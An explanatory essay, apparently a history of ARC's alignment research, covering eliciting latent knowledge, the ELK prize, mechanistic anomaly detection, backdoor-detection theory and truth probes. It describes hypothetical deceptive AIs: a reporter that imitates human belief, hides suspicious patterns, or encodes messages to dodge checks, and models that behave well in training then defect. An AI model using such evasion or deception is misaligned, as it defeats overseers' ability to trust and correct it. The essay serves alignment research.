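Here $s'$ is a situation as the model represents it, $O'(s')$ is the footage it would produce, and $P$ gives a person's beliefs about which situation $s$, in human terms, produced that footage. A cat in a room and a hacked camera showing the same scene produce the same footage, so the shortcut gives the answer "cat" both times. Christiano thought the shortcut could easily be simpler than the right conversion, even with his new training process.

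He looked for ways round this. People would notice a slightly worse hack, so the shortcut's answers should change abruptly between very similar situations, while the right conversion's should not. He couldn't turn this difference into a training method. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he considered keeping the model ignorant of people so it couldn't simulate them. But some information would always leak, and the training answers alone would reveal how people see the world. He also disliked any method whose safety depended on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable model.

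### ARC's worst-case method

Christiano had described this method in March 2021, the month before he announced ARC. He starts with a training algorithm and tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he succeeds, he looks for an algorithm that would avoid that failure. If he can't, he works out the algorithm in more detail, which makes flaws easier to find. He also rejects any algorithm that would leave its users unable to compete with less careful developers. He stops when he has a precise algorithm and still can't tell a plausible failure story. If he can't find such an algorithm, he hopes to learn why alignment might be impossible in some simple case.

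A plausible story doesn't have to be likely, but it must not contradict anything known about the world or machine learning. In one of his stories, a model predicted everything, including people, by simulating atoms, and never formed the concepts that people use. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But a model could still use concepts that were finer than people's, or just alien to them, which would raise the original difficulty again, so he kept a revised version of the story.

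The method's main attraction is speed, because ARC can rule out most algorithms on paper without building them. Christiano also doubted that the models of the time would show the failure he feared most. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), he proposed training a language model to answer questions about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences, then checking whether it would also report their tone honestly. He thought the experiment valuable and gave it roughly even odds of a strong positive result. But he didn't expect a system like GPT-3 to become a human simulator, though he thought this would eventually be a severe problem, so even a good result would not have resolved his main worry.

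He put his chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted work on theory and experiments to go on in parallel.

Critics of this approach say that the imagined failures may never happen. Real networks don't predict people by simulating atoms, they argue, and an algorithm that fails on a model that does might still work on every model anyone builds. Christiano replied that some of what capable networks do will probably resemble logical deduction or physical simulation. He had seen no alignment method that works because a model is big and messy, so he doubted that a method that fails on simple thinking would work when the thinking is more complicated. That presumption is reasonable, but it rests on the methods people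 had thought of by 2021. ARC accepts that it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

Obfuscated arguments are an example. In 2025 Barnes listed several sources of hope, one of which was that these arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. If so, worst-case reasoning would have made debate look less promising than it is. But Barnes and Christiano first ran into the problem in experiments with people, and Irving thinks that most later experiments have been too weak to detect it.

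## Eliciting latent knowledge: the report and the prize, 2021 to 2022

In December 2021, ARC turned Christiano's question about honest answers into a problem that outsiders could work on. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that people cannot observe. They called this problem ELK. They went through a series of training methods, found a possible situation in which each would fail, and invited other researchers to help. ARC then offered prizes for better methods.

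### The diamond in the vault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera and many locks, traps and other devices. The owner doesn't know how to operate these devices, so an AI system does it for her. Its main model, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People watch predicted footage and rate it, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search program then compares many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

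The weakness is that people rate only the footage. A plan that stops a burglar and one that lets him swap the diamond for a perfect fake may produce the same footage and get the same rating. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. If the photograph fools the raters, training rewards the AI for letting him do it, even if the AI could easily have stopped him.

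More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might defeat any number of sensors, and they did not want owners to have to keep ahead of their own security system. Instead, they added a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a swap, those calculations must somehow take the swap into account. The owner could reject any plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the theft worked.

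In any solution, the system with a reporter must need only a little more computation than the original, predict about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people can understand. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is easy to see, have people label what happened, and hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano had examined this plan earlier in 2021, and it could again produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

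Christiano and colleagues made the difference precise with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts depend on which others. It gives the probability of each fact once the facts that point to it are known. In a small net for the vault, an arrow might run from "a robber gets in" to "the diamond is in the room", and another from "the diamond is in the room" to "the camera shows a diamond". The researchers supposed that the predictor and the human each have a net. The human's net has nodes for diamonds and robbers, while the predictor's may have nodes for voltages on wires or for what occupies each point in space.

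The direct translator uses a rule to convert the predictor's nodes into the human's. To find the diamond, for instance, it could check which points in space contain diamond and whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator takes the shortcut Christiano had already described, and fills in the human's net as a person would, using only the actions and the footage.

The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in four cases.

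| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber clumsily puts up a picture of it and takes the real one | Someone putting up a picture | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

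Training can use only the first three cases. Both reporters answer all three correctly, so they have the same loss, and the data doesn't steer gradient descent toward either one. They disagree in the last case, where the owner most needs an honest answer.

Mistakes in the labels would give the human simulator an advantage over the direct translator, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had both written earlier. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because they saw several ways to reduce errors, such as penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, or having a second AI point out a rater's possible mistakes. They also expected any method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data to tolerate a few errors.

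### Better labels

The report presents Christiano's worst-case method as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible case where that training would produce a dishonest reporter. To win a round, the breaker must describe a case where the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question that the model clearly understands.

The builder first looks for people who know more than the raters. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool observers, and label the results herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by searching. The operator exploits one, while an observer happens to check three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and training on the operator's labels corrects it.

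But training could also produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels about as well as an honest one could, yet it would still miss an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants might run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain the results, so that the operator knows more and could label more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification, debate or a similar method makes such assistants honest, but still see a problem with the amount of compute required. Gradient descent can learn things that people cannot easily reach by reasoning, so a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train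 than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited compute, the assistants may never know as much as the predictor, and the reporter could learn to simulate the best-informed human that the available compute allows.

The builder next proposes using gradient descent to improve the human's understanding directly. In this approach, called imitative generalisation, a program searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions. People would then adopt the improved net and use it to label cases. Even if this worked, the best net might have no node for diamonds, so people using it could predict the footage but might no longer be able to say whether the diamond was there.

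All these methods improve the labels without examining how the reporter arrives at its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that such feedback cannot guarantee honesty. They define an honest answer about a fact $Y$ as the value that is most probable given the agent's own beliefs and its observations $o$:

$$\Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every other value } \hat{y}.$$

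If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator's judgments. Training may still produce such an agent if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. One example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would accept, and the difference will show only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

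Their second result assumes that training does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training does, because gradient descent finds some networks more easily than others, and people who expect honesty to generalise are counting on that tendency. The theorem still shows that good labels alone do not determine whether the trained agent is honest. ARC already suspected this in 2022. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set the rules of the contest, advised entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and make the loss depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

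### When the model's concepts are not human ones

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of the missing diamond node an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and categories that a person or model uses to describe the world. In the standard example, a model represents the world as atoms while its overseers think in solid objects. A model might also predict society from principles that never mention what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues expected real mismatches to be less tidy than these examples. They could recognise some of the calculations inside large language models but couldn't recognise many others, and they worried most about ways of thinking so messy that people wouldn't recognise them as concepts at all.

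It may be possible to bridge a mismatch between an AI's concepts and a person's. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a thought experiment in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the program and a renderer that turns it into video of people walking about. Discovering the program's rules from inside the universe might have taken tens of thousands of years. Someone who could watch it run might match its parts to everyday objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once found. But a training process needs a general test for the right match, and ARC didn't have one.

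They also guessed that this could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest might come from predictors that run their own learning or planning processes. An inner process could acquire latent knowledge of its own, and someone would then have to solve ELK again for that process.

To keep the task manageable, ARC asked for honest answers only to straightforward questions, meaning questions that already make sense to people and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. Suppose a model represents the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair. If a woman asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the model should still say yes, because the chair's persistence is her explanation for why it looks the same. If someone has secretly replaced it with a matching chair, telling her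 that nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong.

Other questions have no clear answer, and ARC allows the reporter to get these wrong. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, but they would agree that it never grew on a plant. If tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say "seven" when Alice asked for a random number, ARC would accept "chance" as the explanation, since people have no better one. But if the machines had replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and made him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he answered from what he learned at school.

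Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this alone would be enough to make a powerful AI safe. If a person can find out whether she will be fed, unharmed and free to think tomorrow, she can let her future self answer harder questions about what she wants, and that future self can do the same.

Subtle manipulation could still push this process off course. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a ten-second advertisement, carefully designed by someone who wants more paperclips, that leads a viewer to devote himself five years later to making paperclips. He would notice nothing wrong at any stage. The report suggests comparing his conclusion with those he would have reached after watching other advertisements, but ARC had not worked out how to do this.

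### Penalties on the reporter

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, their inner workings might. Developers can add a penalty to the reporter's loss, weighted by a number $\lambda$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on labelled questions} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

Both reporters answer the labelled questions correctly, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The builder has to find a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

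The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Penalizing complexity favours the direct translator only if the dictionary is simpler than that model, and the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model doesn't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. They imagine people in this world who see only rough counts of living cells and think in terms of objects that move diagonally or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so the dictionary can be longer than the model of human reasoning if the objects are large enough.

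A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. Direct translation is slow if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes and an answer depends on many of them, but simulating a person's reasoning takes the same time however large the predictor is. The three authors were less sure of this counterexample. The direct translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already made, and some inferences are extremely hard to make from the footage alone. A clever choice of training questions might therefore slow the human simulator down enough that answering honestly would be faster. They had no such set of questions, but they couldn't rule one out.

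The order of the predictor's calculations also helps the builder tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. The human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes last. An honest reporter can often stop earlier, once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce the values the reporter reads.

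The breaker responds with a counterexample in which a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A dishonest reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the reporter may learn it.

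Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a Japanese recording. A translator who carries on fluently is making it up. A reporter that translates one predictor's knowledge should likewise produce gibberish with another, while the human simulator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. But a dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and producing gibberish with any other. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a huge simulation based on a few physical laws would.

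Consistency checks compare the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the vault stops him 1 per cent of the time. The vault's actions also tamper with the camera 1 per cent of the time, but the chance of tampering rises to 49 per cent when they repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned this, while people see nothing special about the memory access.

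The diamond then appears safe about half the time. People consider a successful defence and tampering equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about 25 per cent of cases, and almost never both. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases, or $0.25 \times 0.25$. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases, a successful defence in 1 per cent, and both in about 0.5 per cent, as expected for unrelated events. A penalty for suspicious patterns would therefore favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

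A dishonest reporter could respond by looking for the patterns people would find suspicious and adjusting its answers to hide them. To do this, it would need information about where people's expectations are wrong. It might get that from a model only twice as large as the human's, which would take relatively little computation to run if the predictor were a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues called their general case against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

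These counterexamples depend heavily on the possibility that simulating a person takes far less computation than translating the predictor. If real predictors are easy to translate, several of the penalties might work, so ARC would still have used them in an emergency. With a powerful AI and little time, it would have trained many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejected any plan if even one reporter flagged tampering. A reporter that flags a problem people would miss is probably not just simulating people.

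The approach that most excited ARC was to select reporters by why their answers are consistent, though the idea was still vague. A direct translator and a human simulator might both say that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. The direct translator's answers might fit together because the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit together because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If a program could trace these reasons, training could favor reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor, but ARC had no good definition of a reason.

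### The prize

ARC ran its contest in January and February 2022, and entrants could win without solving ELK. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples described so far, and up to $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

ARC also gave a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals by David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses several ideas of this kind. One was to install extra sensors, keep their readings out of the predictor's training and show them to the people who label the data. But the reporter might then learn to predict what those sensors would show and simulate a person who had seen everything. Another was to run experiments afterward, such as X-raying the room, but sufficiently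 advanced tampering could fake the results. For example, tiny machines that had replaced an egg could imitate the sound of its shell cracking and make a yolk on demand.

A subtler proposal is to measure how quickly an AI could expose past tampering, and to treat quick exposure as a warning sign. ARC imagined a world in which tampering for $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes ten to undo, so it is easy to spot. An attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo. Faking evidence of tampering from scratch would be faster, so the most thorough tampering would look the least suspicious.

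In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received the largest prize, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

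The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, although most explored approaches it had also considered.

The most common winning idea was to make the reporter useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should carry more information about that state than answers that simulate human beliefs. But a reporter could pass on information in code, through its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that the footage always leaves some facts uncertain, and the reporter could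 encode its message in what it says about them. One of these facts is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might choose its answer to that question to fit the code, whether or not the answer is true.

Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In one example, a series of robbers each put a screen in front of the camera, the first in one second, the next in half a second, and so on. The tenth is so fast that the screen goes up between two frames. This attempt hardly differs from the ninth, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Christiano had noticed the same kind of jump in 2021 but hadn't found a way to use it.

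A small change is hard to define. The natural measure is how far the predictor's internal values move, but a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely move those values, even though it greatly changed the world they describe. An honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly and would be penalized for doing so.

Several other entrants tried to limit what the reporter could learn about the footage. Some restricted how many of the predictor's internal values it could read. This fails for much the same reason as the penalty on late calculations, since a few values may be enough to tell what people will believe but not what is true. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous entrant, suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed the footage. However,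 the best compression might record only what a person would believe. ARC was not sure that any model could compute such a compression efficiently, and conceded that the proposal would make dishonest reporting harder.

Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's state until the reporter gave a different answer, rerunning the rest of the prediction, and having people check whether the reporter's other answers changed sensibly. For instance, if the reporter now said the diamond was missing, it should no longer say that the camera has a clear view of it. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats the altered values as a coded description of the imagined change and answers as a person would if told about that change.

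Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. With a weak predictor, honesty may be the simplest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. Many machine learning researchers hope ordinary training will work this way. ARC objected that a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of making predictions and rely on it more and more as training went on. An honest reporter would need a new dictionary to translate the new method as soon as it appeared. A reporter that answered honestly about the old method and simulated a person for the new one might be simpler.

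The contest gives only limited evidence about whether ELK can be solved. ARC judged the proposals itself and let the breaker assume anything consistent, however unlikely. It also admitted that its standards varied somewhat between the two halves of the contest. Still, ARC could break every method proposed in nearly 200 attempts.

### Objections to the problem

People and neural networks are not Bayes nets, so critics of the worst-case method can again object that the imagined failures may never happen. Christiano and colleagues give much the same reply as before, and add that it would be odd for a reliable method to fail just because a predictor was neatly structured. This is a fair argument against a method that claims to work in every case, but it does not show that the failures are likely.

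Optimists give two main reasons why ELK may not need a worst-case solution. Training on easy questions may produce honest answers to hard ones, even in very capable models. Or developers may be able to rely on weaker systems, whose work people can still check, until those systems help find something better. ARC accepted that either could happen, but wanted a solution that did not depend on them. It also argued that experimenters would learn which warning signs to look for even if the search failed.

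A more philosophical complaint is that ARC never defined what it means for a model to know something. The three authors replied that they could do without a definition as long as every proposal failed in an obvious way. For example, if the predictor forecasts the footage correctly only because it has represented a theft, and the reporter denies the theft, the failure is clear without a theory of knowledge. They expected to need a better definition only after considerable progress.

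Friedl and colleagues give a formal definition, but they assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. They ask what would count as an honest answer if the question referred to nothing in the agent's model of the world.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about where a solution would get its information. Suppose a reporter trained on a limited set of objective questions could learn to translate any human concept correctly, including those that depend on human values. Its training data would contain nothing about values, so its knowledge of them must have come from somewhere else. One reply in the discussion was that the puzzle already assumes a true boundary for each concept and a method that keeps getting closer to it. ARC avoids much of the difficulty by restricting itself to straightforward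 questions, so its reporter does not have to answer questions about borderline cases or about what is good.

The problem was not new. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written about ontology mismatches for years, and Christiano and colleagues credited them. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, where it said its main contribution was to present many possible approaches and explain more precisely why the problem seemed hard.

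### What ARC kept and what it dropped

Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. He and his two co-authors hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to either a solution or a clear understanding of the obstacle.

ARC instead changed its approach. By 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the report's methods, except those related to heuristic explanations, as alternatives that ARC was no longer pursuing. None of the later publications it lists develops the penalties on complexity, computation time or late calculations, or the plans for better labels.

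The Alignment Research Center's later work was closest to the vague idea about reasons for consistency. ARC described its next paper, on the presumption of independence, as addressing an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK. While other researchers began testing language models for latent knowledge, ARC looked for a way to tell whether a model had produced a familiar output for a different reason than usual.

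## Detecting behaviour that has an unusual cause, from 2022

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano proposed a way to protect the diamond without a reporter. The idea is to explain why the diamond normally appears on camera, then check whether that explanation still accounts for the picture in each new case. If it doesn't, the owner rejects the plan. She doesn't need the model to describe the world in her terms, and she doesn't need to know beforehand what tampering looks like.

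ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). It looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. MAD should flag an ordinary input that the model handles in an unusual way, but not a strange input that it handles in the usual way. By the end of 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on this approach.

### One picture, two causes

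The picture of a diamond is a precise pattern of millions of pixels. Cameras at different angles show consistent views of the diamond, and it hardly changes from moment to moment. A model wouldn't predict all this by chance, so something in its weights must produce the pattern. ARC wanted to explain the pattern using only the weights and inputs, not how the model came about. It did not yet have a formal definition of an explanation, and hoped to find one using heuristic arguments, a looser alternative to proof.

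Suppose the model simulates physics. The explanation, written $\pi$, might then be that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same between frames, so the light stays the same too.

On an ordinary night nobody touches the diamond, so its atoms stay where they are. Every step of $\pi$ then holds, and $\pi$ explains the picture.

On another night a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture is the same, but the atoms are arranged differently, so a step of $\pi$ fails. The diamond still seems to be there only because the robber noted how it looked and made a fake that reflects light the same way. If he hacks the camera instead, a different step fails, because the camera no longer picks up light from the pedestal.

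The test would detect even an atom-for-atom copy of the diamond. Part of $\pi$ is that the atoms stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances. But the swap was a very large disturbance that someone had engineered to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suggested that if a robber could keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be fair to say that he hadn't stolen it.

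Real models will have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and a few cases of tampering may slip into the training data. Suppose that reason $k$ produces the picture with probability $p_k$. The developer picks a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share she thinks tampering could have. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if it covers nearly all of the training cases:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k} p_k.$$

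For a new case, the test finds the plausibly good set that explains the picture least well. If that set fails to explain the picture, the test treats the case as abnormal.

For example, suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 90 per cent of training cases, the locks stopped a thief in 9.99 per cent, and unnoticed tampering produced the picture in 0.01 per cent. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent, a set that leaves out tampering is still plausibly good. That set doesn't explain the picture on a night when someone tampers with the camera, so the test flags that night. No plausibly good set can leave out the locks, so a night when the locks stop a thief passes the test.

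The test can raise false alarms even on familiar cases. If a billion equally common reasons keep the diamond on camera and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the test can leave out any one of them, so it can't distinguish a harmless reason from tampering. ARC considered this manageable, since a smaller $\varepsilon$ would fix it.

### Deceptive alignment and safe distillation

Christiano hoped that the same test would catch deceptive alignment. He imagined a network that learns to predict videos but is trying to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. Its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to predict honestly stays fixed. Later it starts making false predictions to help a robot rebellion, so its predictions now vary with its strategy. Both behaviours use the same parts of the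 network, but the explanation for the training behaviour doesn't cover the later one.

Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, discussed a simpler case in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An AI checks the date every day. It behaves well before day 50 and will kill everyone after that, but training stops at day 40. Any explanation of why it was harmless in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, that step of the explanation fails, and the detector raises an alarm without any information about what the AI is about to do.

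The operators could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm. Christiano accepted that this would not be enough if the shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge the case even after the alarm.

Since it is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, ARC usually worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, which former ARC researcher Dávid Matolcsi describes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Developers have a trusted model $T$ that solves problems slowly, through long chains of written reasoning. They train a faster and smarter model $U$ to give the same answers, but $U$ may be a schemer that will stop cooperating once it is in use. An anomaly is any case where $U$ does something that $T$ would not have done. The detector has to notice these cases in about the time $U$ takes, so it can't run $T$ to check. Since $U$ has learned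 to match $T$, the information needed to predict $T$'s answer should be somewhere inside $U$.

Matolcsi doubts that having $T$ helps much beyond settling the definition. ARC's rough plan was to match parts of $U$ with parts of $T$ that do the same job. But $T$ might play chess by searching every possible continuation, while $U$ is a neural network that picks good moves without such a search. They will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching $U$'s neurons to steps of an exhaustive search. If the models can also use search engines or consult people, the reasons for their agreement will include facts about the outside world that nobody can derive from either model.

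### ARC's backdoor game

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a clean test of MAD, because a researcher who plants one knows exactly when the abnormal mechanism is at work. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this test into a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender:

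1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a normal function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$. The function answers every input with 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ decides the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but agree with $f$ almost everywhere else:

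$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned one, and $x^*$ is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The defender can see the whole function and the input. The input matters because Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible study of the model alone would reveal. It also matters that the trigger is random, because attackers who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original.

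With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the class's VC dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

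where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To do so, the defender trains a new model on examples labelled by the suspect function, repeats this many times with fresh examples, and takes a majority vote of the new models' outputs on the given input. If the majority differs from the suspect function's output, the defender reports a backdoor. The defender trains each new model on so few examples that they probably include none of the altered inputs. If $d$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each model can use about 200,000 examples, and the proof bounds the defender's probability of error at about 0.15 per cent.

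In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC doubts that this defence would carry over to deceptive alignment. It argues that $\varepsilon$ would indeed be small, because training would have corrected a model that misbehaved more often. But training new models could produce the same deception again, and a deceptively aligned model's trigger isn't random, since it depends on how the model reasons about whether it is still in training.

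The results are worse for a defender with realistic computing time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, the defender can also efficiently detect backdoors in those functions. But for logical circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, the attacker wins. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, including a program that scrambles circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker changes a random-looking function at a single input and scrambles the result. Even when given the trigger, the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

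Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a precise construction, but it does produce networks that are hard to understand. ARC saw a possible solution. A defender with the attacker's secret key could find the backdoor easily, and developers might have a similar advantage because they can watch the whole training process.

Decision trees were a more encouraging case. A decision tree tests the bits of its input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth $k$ receives one input in $2^k$. Suppose that the normal and backdoored trees disagree on at most one input in $2^{60}$. The trigger leads to a leaf in each tree, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If both leaves were less than 30 levels deep, more than one input in $2^{60}$ would reach both, so at least one leaf must be at least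 30 levels deep. In a normal tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf at least that deep. The defender therefore only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer without running the function on any other inputs. They thought such defences had a better chance of working against deceptive alignment, but had few examples. An obvious extension to logical formulas is to flag any input that produces a rare combination of values inside the formula. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a formula with a backdoor on exactly one input in which every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight.

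### Experiments on latent knowledge

Most researchers who looked for latent knowledge in language models used probes. A probe is a simple formula that takes a model's activations, which are the values of its neurons, and returns a score, such as the probability that a statement is true.

Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), fitted a probe without telling it any correct answers, so that it couldn't learn to copy human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", and gives the model both versions. If the probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, its loss is

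$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p^+,\,p^-\big)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Truth fits this pattern, but so do other things, such as a character's belief in a statement, which also reverses when the statement is negated. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that methods of this kind pick up prominent features of the text that aren't knowledge. This is close to ARC's worry about the human simulator, since a consistent set of answers may describe somebody's beliefs instead of the facts.

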